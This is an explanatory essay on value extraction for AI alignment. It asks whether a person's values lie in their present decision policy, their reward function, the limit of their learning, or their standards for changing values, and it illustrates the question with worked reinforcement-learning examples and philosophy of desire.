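# Whether Human Values Lie in How People Decide Now or in the Learning That Shapes Their Decisions

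## Deciding, learning and the places where values might lie

Value extraction means working out what a person values from a description of their brain or behaviour, so that an artificial intelligence (AI) can serve those values. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Writing human values down by hand looks unpromising, since even small errors could lead a very capable system to bad results. Some researchers would therefore have the AI learn the values from people. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim as learning a utility function (a numerical score for how good each course of events is) from human behaviour and having the AI maximise it. This is "ambitious" in contrast to imitation, because an AI that copied a person perfectly could do no better than that person, while one that knew what the person cared about might.

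Behaviour is weak evidence of what people value, though, because many different goals fit the same actions, as one reader objected in a comment on that post. The reader added that looking inside the brain helps only if one knows how to interpret what one finds there. Several proposals would still use information from inside the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, considers inferring the reward function that the brain learns from. MetaEthical.AI, a scheme introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes a complete causal model of the brains in question.

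Even with a complete model, interpretation is difficult partly because brains keep learning. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) describes two kinds of mechanism by which animals may adapt: shifts in the ongoing activity of their neurons, and plasticity, which is lasting change in the connections between neurons. Preferences change too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with AI systems partly constructs users' preferences, so a system that serves what they want at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

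A trained AI model can be a simpler case. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, from the measure of success that taught the agent to pursue them, such as the reward signal that eating the ice cream causes. Once a model's training has stopped, it still pursues those states, but the measure of success is only a fact about its past. People keep revising what they have learned to pursue while they pursue it. A full description of a person's brain would therefore include both how the person decides now and the learning processes that are changing how they decide. Someone with that description could work out where the changes would lead, and might also find the person's own opinions about which changes are for the better, but the description would not identify any of these as the person's values.

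### Terms and notation

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes such an agent as having a policy, a reward signal, a value function and, in some cases, a model of its surroundings. The same parts can be used to describe a person, with some adjustment.

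Let θ_t stand for the state of a person's brain at time t, meaning the memories, habits, skills and expectations that affect how the person acts and learns. A time-slice is a person's complete state at one moment, without their past or future.

The decision policy is the rule by which a person, as they are at a given moment, turns what they perceive and remember into action. It is written π_θ, where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that someone in state θ takes action a in situation s. Sutton and Barto count anything from a simple lookup table to an extensive search as a policy, so agonising over a job offer for an afternoon is part of carrying out the policy. The agonising may also change the person, in which case they are learning too. θ usually contains more than π_θ shows at any moment. For instance, when a response is no longer rewarded, animals suppress it rather than unlearn or forget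 it, and the old behaviour remains stored in the brain after new behaviour replaces it.

The learning rule is the rule by which experience changes the decision policy. If e_t is what happens to the person at time t, and R_t is the reward that comes with it, then

θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, e_t, R_t)

where U is the learning rule. The rule acts on θ, and because the policy depends on θ, a changed θ generally brings a changed policy with it.

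The reward function is the brain's evaluation of what happens to it, insofar as that evaluation drives learning. It supplies the R_t in the formula. In the textbook setting the environment gives the agent this number, but a brain has to produce it itself. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists several ways the brain's reward differs from the textbook version. It has many components, including food, water, sleep, affection and social recognition. Much of it is homeostatic, so water is highly rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being so once the thirst has gone. It also changes over a lifetime.

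Not all rewards are innate. Money is the usual example of a secondary reward, one that the genome does not encode, and the survey treats how secondary rewards develop from primary, innate ones as an open question. Songbirds are the best-understood case. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when it sings better than expected and fire less when it sings worse. The bird had to learn the standard for its singing, but that standard now functions as a reward. It therefore matters whether "the" reward function means all of it or only the innate part.

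The learned value of a thing or action, V, is the brain's current estimate of how rewarding it will be. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, R − V, and a series of well-known studies found dopamine neurons in the midbrain whose firing tracks a quantity of this kind. The simplest learning rule moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward that has just arrived:

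V ← V + α(R − V)

The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old V. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 only the latest experience counts, and close to 0 the person hardly learns at all. After n applications of the rule the original estimate still carries a weight of (1 − α)^n, so first impressions fade without ever quite vanishing. (In the full theory V also includes the rewards that a choice leads to later on. For a plate of food one can leave these out.)

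"Learned value" is a technical term for a prediction. Whether such predictions are what a person values in the ordinary sense is a substantive question, and using the word "value" for both does not answer it.

The limit is the state that θ_t would approach as t grows if learning or reflection continued under stated conditions. The definition must include these conditions because U takes experience as an input, and different experience may lead to a different limit. A limit does not always exist. Sutton and Barto show that when rewards vary from one occasion to the next and α stays constant, the estimates keep shifting with each new reward.

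### Marge and the frog legs

In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) describes a woman named Marge who has never tasted frog legs. She believes she will hate them, and the thought of eating them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some anyway to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them, eats the rest happily and orders them on later occasions.

Pober gives no numbers, but invented ones make the case easier to follow. Suppose Marge's learned value for frog legs starts at −1, the reward each time she eats them is +2, and her learning rate is 0.5. The expected and actual rewards for chicken are always 0.8, so eating it teaches her nothing. This example differs from Pober's because he distinguishes what a person believes about a food from what the reward system predicts about it. His Marge holds a belief about frog legs, while the −1 here is her reward system's prediction.

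At the first tasting she expects −1 and gets 2, a prediction error of 3. Her estimate rises by half of that error, from −1 to 0.5. The second tasting brings an error of 1.5 and an estimate of 1.25, and the third raises the estimate to 1.625. After n tastings, her estimate is V = 2 − 3 × 0.5^n, so each tasting closes half of the remaining gap.

| Tastings so far | Learned value of frog legs | Learned value of chicken | Dish with the higher learned value |
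|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | Chicken |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Chicken |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.8 | Frog legs |
| 3 | 1.625 | 0.8 | Frog legs |

Suppose that, except when she is being polite at parties, Marge always picks the dish with the higher learned value. Reinforcement learning researchers call this greedy choice. If no host ever serves her frog legs, she eats chicken for the rest of her life and her estimate for frog legs stays at −1. If one host does, her estimate rises to 0.5, still below chicken's 0.8. She goes back to chicken, and because she never tastes frog legs again, her estimate stays at 0.5. If two hosts serve them, her estimate reaches 1.25. She then picks frog legs herself, and each plate brings her estimate closer to 2.

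So a person with a fixed learning rule, reward function and starting state could reach any of three limits, depending on the number of dinner invitations.

The middle case is somewhat contrived, because it depends on the learning rate. A single tasting raises her value for frog legs to −1 + 3α, which exceeds her value for chicken whenever α is above 0.6. Pober's Marge, who orders frog legs after one good dinner, must learn faster than this one or think less of chicken. But getting stuck is common. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy learner on 2,000 random problems, each with ten options whose rewards varied around a fixed average, and let it make 1,000 choices in each. It found the best option in about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best option were disappointing, and it never tried that option again.

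If Marge chose at random at one dinner in ten, she would keep sampling both dishes for life, and her estimate for frog legs would approach 2 whatever happened at the parties. She would also keep eating chicken at about one dinner in twenty, even after learning that frog legs were more rewarding. Real animals behave somewhat like this. They continue to explore other options even when the rules of a task are stable, according to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, though their behaviour often changes in sudden jumps, unlike Marge's steady halving of the gap. Real rewards also vary, since a third plate of frog legs in one evening would be worth less than the first. A strictly greedy Marge with a constant reward is oversimplified, but her case shows that a limit can depend on how a person chooses and what they happen to encounter, as well as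 on how they learn.

Arguments can have the same effect as the dinners. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader pointed out that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values, which makes it hard to say what a complete utility function for that person would be. The post's author suggested taking the person as they are today, memories included, and asking what they would do in various situations from then on. For Marge, this fixes the starting state but leaves all three limits possible. The author acknowledged that people in general may also end up with different goals depending on which of two convincing moral arguments they hear. Another participant hoped that the order of arguments would rarely have a decisive effect on anything he now considers very important, and that his eventual values would still cluster around his present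 ones. Whether that holds depends on how particular people learn, and the definitions do not settle it.

### Four views of what Marge values

Suppose that, as Marge heads to the first party, someone has a complete description of her brain and wants to know what she values. There are four views about where in the description to look.

- Values lie in how a person decides now: people value whatever their present decision policy pursues.
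- Values lie in what drives learning: people value whatever their reward function favours, and on some versions only the innate part of it counts.
- Values lie where learning and reflection would lead: people value what they would value at the limit, under conditions that the holder of the view has to state.
- Values lie in a person's standards for changing their values: people value what they would come to value through changes that those standards approve.

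If values lie in how Marge decides now, she values chicken over frog legs and would rather avoid frog legs. This view is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives as the most widely held theory of desire, that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Marge has no such disposition towards frog legs, but she does have one towards sparing her host's feelings. It is strong enough to make her taste the frog legs, so a careful reading of her policy would include it too. An examiner who came back after her second tasting would find her ranking of the dishes reversed. On this view her values have changed, and the earlier reading need not have been mistaken.

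If Marge's values lie instead in what drives her learning, she already values frog legs, at 2 against 0.8 for chicken, although she would deny it. More exactly, she values something about them, such as the taste, since evolution is unlikely to have given her a value specific to frog legs. Her expectation of −1 is then an error about her own values, which she corrects at the party. The corresponding theory in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* holds that what a person desires depends on which representations drive reward-based learning. Pober thinks it plainly wrong that Marge desired frog legs all along, and locates desire in the reward that her brain expects. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers the innate reward function as a description of a person's most fundamental values.

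*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests measuring rewards by working backwards from prediction errors. Marge's expectation before her first bite was −1 and the error is 3, so the reward must be 2. Before that bite there is no error to measure, so the examiner would have to simulate the tasting or understand the circuits that would produce the reward.

A person who holds that values lie where learning and reflection would lead cannot say how much Marge values frog legs until the conditions are specified. If she has tasted every dish many times, the value is 2. If her life continues as it would have anyway, the value may be −1, 0.5 or 2, depending on her social engagements. Extrapolation means working out what someone would value after more knowledge, thought or growth, and making that the target. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which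 an AI would serve what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together.

With unlimited tasting, the limit and the reward function give the same number, because a learned value that keeps receiving a constant reward converges on that reward. But the two views give different results if the tasting stops early, if the reward changes as Marge grows older, or if reflection changes what she eats for reasons unrelated to taste.

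Reasons of that last sort matter on the view that values lie in a person's standards for changing their values. These standards, called higher-order criteria, are the ones a person uses to decide what to value or how to decide, as opposed to what to do. To apply this view, we need to know which of the changes in the table Marge would approve by her own criteria, but the table doesn't include them, so we have to add some. Pober mentions that Marge keeps an open mind about the smell and presentation as the dish arrives, so perhaps she thinks that people should judge food by trying it. In that case the rise from −1 meets her standards, and by those standards a halt at 0.5 would presumably be the result of too few dinners, which gives her no reason to rank chicken higher. But suppose she thinks it is cruel to eat frogs, and is glad that her disgust keeps her from doing so. Then the climb towards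 2 is value drift, a change in her values that her own standards for changing them did not bring about, and at the start she values continuing not to want frog legs.

*New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* draws roughly this line, between changes that come from satisfying a person's higher-order criteria and changes that come from noise, bias or mere association. The rule V ← V + 0.5(R − V) appears to be little more than association. The Marge who trusts her palate and the Marge who pities frogs could attend the same parties, eat the same food and reach the same value of 1.625, but only the first would have a standard that supports the result.

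## The view that values lie in how a person decides now

If Marge's values lie in her present decision policy, an examiner needs to know only the state of her brain on the way to the party, not how many hosts will serve her frog legs or how long she should reflect. She has three possible limits but only one present policy, and that policy determines what she does. Defenders of this view can draw on a theory of desire, arguments that other times do not count, and accounts of how brains come to pursue things.

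### Desire as a disposition to act

On the simplest action-based theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard objection, that a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but may not want to. The philosopher Michael Smith defends the more common version, in which wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Someone who wants a mango might open the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on which they think will get them one. On this version, the woman does not count as wanting to stutter, because she is not disposed to do whatever she believes would make her stutter.

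A person can have a disposition without acting on it. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, points out that people keep their desires while asleep and when a stronger desire wins. Someone may even want the weather to cool down, provided they would try to cool it if they came to believe they could. The decision policy π_θ(a | s) likewise covers situations the person never meets. An examiner with a full description of the policy would therefore know much more than one with only a record of past behaviour.

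Pineda-Oliva also argues against the rival theory that to want something is for it to seem good. Someone who wants to ask the boss for a raise normally stops wanting to ask once they have asked. Asking may still seem to have been a good idea, so the rival theory doesn't explain why the desire ended. If the desire was a disposition to bring the conversation about, it ended because the conversation had happened. A desire for a long and healthy life seems to be an exception, but Pineda-Oliva replies that such a desire takes a lifetime to satisfy. The argument works better for desires than for values in the everyday sense, since people go on valuing friendships they already have. A defender of the dispositional view would have to count the disposition to look after a friendship as valuing it.

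### Why other times might not count

A theory of desire describes what a person wants at a given time. It leaves open whether an AI serving Marge should also consider what she wanted last year or will want next year. Some philosophers of rationality give reasons to consider only what she wants now.

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends two claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that what a person ought to think at one time does not depend directly on what they think at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that a person's beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss has defended a similar position, known as time-slice epistemology.

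Hedden's opening example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about the right interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank is clearly irrational. Hedden explains this by Frank's evidence rather than by the more obvious idea that people must stay consistent with their earlier selves. Frank has the same evidence all day, and the same evidence supports the same beliefs, whoever has it. For the same reason, two physicists with identical evidence would have to agree.

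To show that identity over time is irrelevant to what a person ought to believe, Hedden imagines a machine that destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But anyone who knows a duplicate's evidence can work out what that duplicate ought to believe without settling that question. Hedden adds that rationality means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

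That paper deals only with belief, but the book *Reasons without Persons* defends the view for rationality in general. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hedden bases rational action on the beliefs and desires the person has at the time. On this view, Marge's later love of frog legs would have no more authority over her on the way to the party than another guest's love of them, though either could be evidence that the dish is good.

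The main objection is that thinking takes time. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rational norms govern processes, and that Hedden's arguments do not count against such norms. Hedden has replied that there may be requirements on reasoning, so long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) gives a more specific counterexample, the norm that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. For example, someone who has decided to spend June in Paris has to work out at some point how to get there.

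Even if Hedden is right, his argument supports at most the part of the view that gives priority to the present. Values could still lie in something other than dispositions to act. Marge's present mental state, for example, also includes her opinions about how her tastes ought to change.

In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a different argument for focusing on the present. He argues against the self-interest theory, which The New York Review of Books summarises as the view that a rational person always acts to make their own life go as well as possible as a whole. According to Rabinowicz (2016), Parfit finds this theory inconsistent because it favours a person's own preferences over other people's but gives equal weight to the preferences that the person has at different times. Parfit thinks that one should be partial in both respects or in neither. Being partial in both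 leads to the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims. A self-interest theorist would count all the frog legs that Marge might enjoy in later years, while a present-aim theorist would start from what she wants now.

Parfit does not straightforwardly support this view, however. Rabinowicz reports that Parfit chose to be partial in neither respect. *Parfit's P*, a commentary on the theory, quotes him as recommending a "critical" version of the present-aim theory, on which some desires may themselves be irrational. On either reading, he does not simply accept people's present aims as they are.

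### Shard theory

These arguments don't explain how a brain comes to have its present dispositions. In 2022, the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an explanation called shard theory. They use "value" for any influence on a person's decisions that operates in particular contexts, including a fondness for doughnuts that the person would rather not have. A shard is a group of such influences that grew out of similar past rewards.

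Pope and Turner assume that genes set the large-scale layout of the brain but leave most of the detailed wiring of the cortex to learning. They also assume that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will perceive next, and that an innate reward system strengthens the thoughts and actions that lead to reward. Concepts such as "juice" or "death" form during a person's life, at places in the brain that vary from person to person, so they infer that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects those concepts and rewards or punishes them directly.

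The main example for this view is a baby with a simple innate circuit that produces reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it, and the circuit produces reward. Her brain then strengthens the earlier computations that contributed to the reward, a process called credit assignment. The next time she sees a pouch within reach, she is more likely to grab it. At this stage she has little more than a reflex to move her arm towards a pouch in front of her.

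Meanwhile, by predicting what she will see and feel, the baby builds a rough model of the room, and in that model a pouch can be behind her. One day she turns round and sees the juice, and her reflex leads her to drink it. The reward makes her more likely to turn round when she thinks there is juice behind her. As she gets better at predicting the results of her movements, the same process strengthens simple planning. Eventually she has a juice shard, a set of influences that make her favour plans she expects to end with her drinking juice. Pope and Turner describe the shard as "bidding" for those plans, but this is a metaphor, as they think most shards are about as sophisticated as a thermostat.

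Credit assignment strengthened computations that involved the juice, because they led to the sip. The baby had no thoughts about her sugar circuit, so credit assignment didn't strengthen any tendency to activate it. If she grows into an adult who likes juice and understands neuroscience, she can foresee that a wire stimulating the circuit would leave her drinking less juice, and her juice shard will count against having it fitted. Pope and Turner therefore deny that the reward function is the person's values, since it shaped her to pursue juice rather than reward itself. They allow that some people also come to value rewarding experiences for their own sake.

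The theory also explains why values seem to change with the situation. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that the rewards that taught people to care for children came mostly when they were face to face with a child, so that care influences their decisions most in the same situation. Marge's disgust and her concern for her host would be separate shards, and the concern would likewise be strongest at the table, with the host watching.

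Pope and Turner themselves mention an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their shard theory explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. They left learning from culture and moral reflection for later work.

A critic trained in cognitive science took up those omissions, arguing that shard theory describes conditioning, only one of the ways people learn. People also direct their attention deliberately and interrupt their habits with conscious plans, and they get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from other people. Conditioning can make someone reach for juice without giving them a concept of it, and people can acquire a concept without any conditioning. The theory also predicts that far-sighted influences, such as a wish to be healthy, will tend to gain control over impulsive ones. The critic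 objected that people's need to diet shows this doesn't happen reliably.

Other critics cite twin studies, which attribute about half of the variation in personality traits to genes. Defenders answer that genes could affect traits by adjusting how the brain learns, without encoding any particular value.

These criticisms mainly concern how the decision policy develops and what it contains. Conscious planning is still part of the policy, so its importance is not a reason to look for values elsewhere. But an examiner who searched Marge's brain only for the effects of past rewards could miss much of what she learned from her parents and books.

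### Values as concepts held in language

The researcher Beren Millidge gave an account in 2023 centred on this cultural learning. Innate rewards are strong when people lack food, water or shelter. In rich countries most people have these most of the time, so innate rewards leave much of their behaviour undetermined. Millidge thinks people then rely on their sense of what they should do, and that they get this sense mostly from the culture around them.

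On this account, the cortex learns concepts by prediction, much as a language model learns from text. It forms similar representations of ideas that occur in similar contexts, including ideas such as fairness and loyalty. The brain also learns to attach approval or disapproval to these representations, which spreads to similar ones. Someone who favours one policy and keeps hearing people praise a second along with it may come to favour the second too, even if the two have no logical connection. Millidge believes much propaganda works this way.

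The concepts guide action in two ways. A person can plan by imagining what someone loyal would do in their situation, and then do it. The cortex also sends signals to the dopamine system, so living up to the idea of loyalty can become rewarding in itself and build habits.

Millidge therefore regards human values as mainly learned concepts, only loosely connected to innate drives. A conversation can change a person's values without changing their drives, and people often act on their values against their drives. This is a reason to think that a person's values are not their innate reward function. The argument applies less clearly to the reward function as a whole, because the signals from the cortex add a learned part to it.

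Much of the account is speculative, as Millidge acknowledges. It also makes a person's present state harder to interpret. A concept, the approval attached to it and the habits built on it can change separately, as when someone keeps judging people by the standards of an ideology they have abandoned. The decision policy reflects all three, so an examiner would have to decide how much weight to give each.

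### Radioman, tics and weakness of will

Warren Quinn's Radioman, from 1993, is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives. His behaviour depends on his beliefs, so he passes the test that excluded the stutter. On Smith's theory he wants the radios on, and an AI that served his present policy would presumably help him turn them on.

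Quinn thinks the disposition gives Radioman no reason to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss agree, because they think people have a reason to do something only if they could rationally conclude, by reflecting, that they have one. When Radioman reflects, he finds nothing that counts in favor of what he is doing. Smithies and Weiss also argue that he has no desire to turn on radios. They think desires do give people reasons, but only because desires are dispositions to feel attracted to some things and averse to others.

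A defender can resist the second step by saying that Radioman has a desire, but it gives him no reason to act. Pineda-Oliva responds to the Radioman objection by maintaining that being motivated is enough for having a desire. But value extraction is about values, and it is harder to say that Radioman values having the radios on.

On Eric Schwitzgebel's approach, values can lie in a person's present state without including Radioman's compulsion. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* treats valuing as a broad pattern of action, thought and feeling. People who value their marriage spend time working through its problems, would compromise their careers for it and feel alarm if their spouse seems to grow distant. Radioman has only one element of such a pattern. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) contrasts this approach with theories that identify valuing with the neural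 structures behind reward and learning. Since thoughts and feelings are as much a part of someone's present state as their tendencies to act, Radioman's case is a reason to look at more of θ than the policy alone, but not to look at other times.

One reply to another counterexample does depend on the past. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. His belief disposes him to do something he doesn't want to do. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that a belief about double faults doesn't have that function. This answers the counterexample, but on a common view a state's function depends on how it arose, through evolution or learning. What the player wants would then depend partly on his history.

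Weakness of will raises a different problem. Suppose a man resolves to give up sweets and avoids the supermarket aisle that has them, but eats them whenever a colleague offers. His policy includes all of this behaviour. Pope and Turner can explain the avoidance by saying that he foresees that seeing sweets would strengthen their pull, and plans around it. But an AI that shops for him has to decide whether to buy sweets, and a list of what he does in each context is not enough to decide that. The AI could follow the influences he endorses. Pope and Turner interpret endorsement as one set of shards favouring the survival of another, which keeps it within his present state. But letting the endorsing shards decide still needs a justification, and a natural one is that they express his own standards for what to value.

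In other cases the dispositions are missing although the value seems to remain. A man with severe depression may stop making an effort for his partner and feel little when she tells him her news, yet insist that he values their relationship. A defender of the view can say that he still has the dispositions but that the illness, like sleep, prevents them from showing. The defender then has to say which conditions count as normal, so the view does need some stated conditions.

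### Means that look like ends

People pursue many things only because they lead to something else, so anyone who reads a person's values from their decision policy has to separate these means from the ends they serve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A good assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

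Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when an AI confuses the two slightly. Let r be the true reward for being in a state, and V* the state's value, which counts the rewards that follow it if one acts in the best way. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale or a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the proxy is simply V*.

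The example has three states. In the common state, where the reward is 0, an agent trying to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving on.

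If, for example, M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an average round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The table gives the three quantities for each state, with V* measured from the common state.

| State | True reward r | Value V* | Proxy r̂ with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because reaching it is the hard part, and the large reward is then one step away. With β = 0.03, the proxy assigns the instrumental goal a reward of 1.9 instead of its true reward of −1. An agent that stays there collects 1.9 proxy reward at every step, while one that keeps going round averages about 1.0. An agent maximising the proxy therefore stays there for ever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, any β above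 about 0.02 has this effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, the worst outcome follows for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, once M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also show how such a proxy could arise. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short sequences of behaviour, and the AI fits rewards by assuming that their choices depended only on the rewards within each sequence. But people also care about where a sequence leaves them. If their choices reflect this, and the data consist of unlimited one-step comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. In the three-state example, this reward leads to the worst outcome whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

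The results about the worst outcome apply only to this example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever people can only rarely reach highly rewarding states but can easily stay in unrewarding states that lead to them.

Their theorems concern an AI that learns from choices, but someone examining a person's policy could make the same mistake. The policy depends on learned values, which usually take later rewards into account. An examiner who assumed that a person pursues everything for its own sake would be mistaking the value function V* for the reward function r.

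An examiner with a complete description of Alice's brain could learn more than her choices so far have revealed, by checking how her behaviour would change with her beliefs. If she eats vegetables for her health, she would switch to ice cream on learning that it was just as healthy. That disposition is part of her present policy, and from it the examiner could tell that the vegetables are a means.

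This check is less reliable for habits. A man who saved every penny through years of poverty may go on saving after he becomes rich, even though he agrees that he no longer needs to. The views disagree about whether his saving is now an end or a leftover means. Pope and Turner would count it among his values in their broad sense, as they count the baby's attraction to juice, which began as a way of getting sugar. Marklund and colleagues assume a true reward function, so their theorems cannot settle the question. But the theorems suggest that if the saving is only a means, an AI that mistakes it for an end could keep him accumulating money for the rest of his life and never help him spend it.

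## The view that values lie in what drives learning

Whether saving is an end for the rich man, or a means he no longer needs, depends on what makes something an end. One answer is that people want for its own sake whatever their brains treat as a reward, and pursue other things because they have learned to associate them with rewards. On this view, the man values saving if putting money in the bank is rewarding in itself, but not if the habit merely survives from the years when saving kept him fed. Several philosophers have defended a theory of desire along these lines, and others have asked whether it would be good for an AI to serve the brain's reward function.

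### From Dretske to Arpaly and Schroeder

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory to Fred Dretske, who argued in 1988 that a creature's desires determine which states of affairs drive its reward-based learning. A rat that wants food, for example, will learn to press a bar that delivers food. Timothy Schroeder went further than Dretske in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), claiming that a desire is nothing more than what plays this role in learning.

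Schroeder starts with what desires usually do, looks for the part of the brain that does it, and identifies desire with that. He finds that a single structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, is behind action, pleasure and some aspects of thought and attention. Carolyn Morillo had used the same method in 1990 and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, because she took the release of dopamine to be pleasure. Activity in the reward system coincides with pleasure, and stimulating the system causes it. But some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats deprived of the system can still enjoy tastes. Schroeder therefore regards pleasure as one of the system's effects. He thinks the system's output amounts to a kind of unconscious learning, and that to desire something is therefore to use representations of it to drive that learning.

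Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They define desiring P intrinsically, meaning for its own sake, as constituting P as a reward. They use "reward" as a technical term for something, earned or not, that triggers the kind of learning that leads a pupil to speak more in class.

Their example is Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. He steps back as his partner approaches, the partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to step that way again, and the smile, or what it signifies, was a reward. He probably wants his partner's approval for its own sake and wants the smile because it is an instance of approval. He still wants approval when he is asleep, so the desire can't be the momentary learning signal. It is a lasting feature of his reward system,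 which is organised so that it would produce a signal if he noticed approval. Pober compares such a state to a light bulb, which is there whether or not it is switched on.

This theory handles some cases that are problems for the view that values lie in how a person decides now. Radioman's disposition to turn on radios is a desire only if having them on also drives his learning. The theory also lets a desire stay constant while its effects vary. A mother who is sleepy or in a low mood may do less for her daughter, but it would be odd to conclude that she cares less about her daughter's welfare at those times. If the strength of her desire is the amount of learning that its satisfaction would cause, it can stay the same even when she does less.

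The main objection is that the theory ignores what people ordinarily mean by desire. The theory allows a creature to want sunny days without feeling good about them, doing anything to bring them about or even being able to move. Defenders have to reply that desire could turn out to be something surprising. Real people act and feel, so an examiner reading a human brain needn't worry much about the motionless creature. But the theory also allows a person to want something she avoids and finds disgusting, and Marge on her way to the party may be such a person.

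### Received and expected reward

Pober shares with Arpaly and Schroeder an account of the brain in which the reward system continuously computes two quantities. Received reward is how much reward the person is getting now. Expected reward is how much the system predicts for the next moment, based on what it has learned about the person's surroundings. The difference between them is the reward prediction error.

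An experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992 helps separate them. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first they pressed the levers somewhat erratically, and their dopamine systems produced a burst of activity when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the burst came when the light blinked instead of when the juice arrived.

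Suppose the juice is worth 1. An untrained monkey expects 0 and gets 1, so the juice produces an error of 1. In a trained monkey, the light raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so the juice produces no error. The trained monkey presumably still wants the juice. So anyone who places desire in the reward system can't identify it only by error signals when the juice arrives, and has to specify whether the reward or the error matters.

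Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to received reward, so people desire what their reward systems treat as rewarding when they get it. In Pober's Revised Reward Theory, desire depends instead on expected reward, which is what the reward system predicts will be rewarding. On his theory, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice, such as the light.

Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish intellectual expectations, which are beliefs, from visceral expectations, which show up as feelings. Pober's theory is about the predictions behind visceral expectations. For example, a man who believes he will love oysters because he read it in a guidebook may not yet desire them.

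The choice between these accounts makes a large difference to value extraction. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, an examiner should look at Marge's reward function. If Pober is right, the examiner should look at her learned values, which are part of her present state. Pober's revision keeps the reward system but comes close to the view that desire lies in how a person decides now.

### Pober's case for expected reward

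Pober contrasts Marge with Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it. But when he bites into it, he finds it far too sweet. His reward system predicted a reward and received none, whereas Marge's received a reward it hadn't predicted.

If desires depend on received reward, Homer didn't desire the Milky Way bar even while his mouth was watering. Pober finds this as wrong as the claim that Marge desired frog legs all along. The more natural description is that Marge acquired a desire at the party and that Homer wanted the bar until he tasted it. In both cases, this description matches the expected reward.

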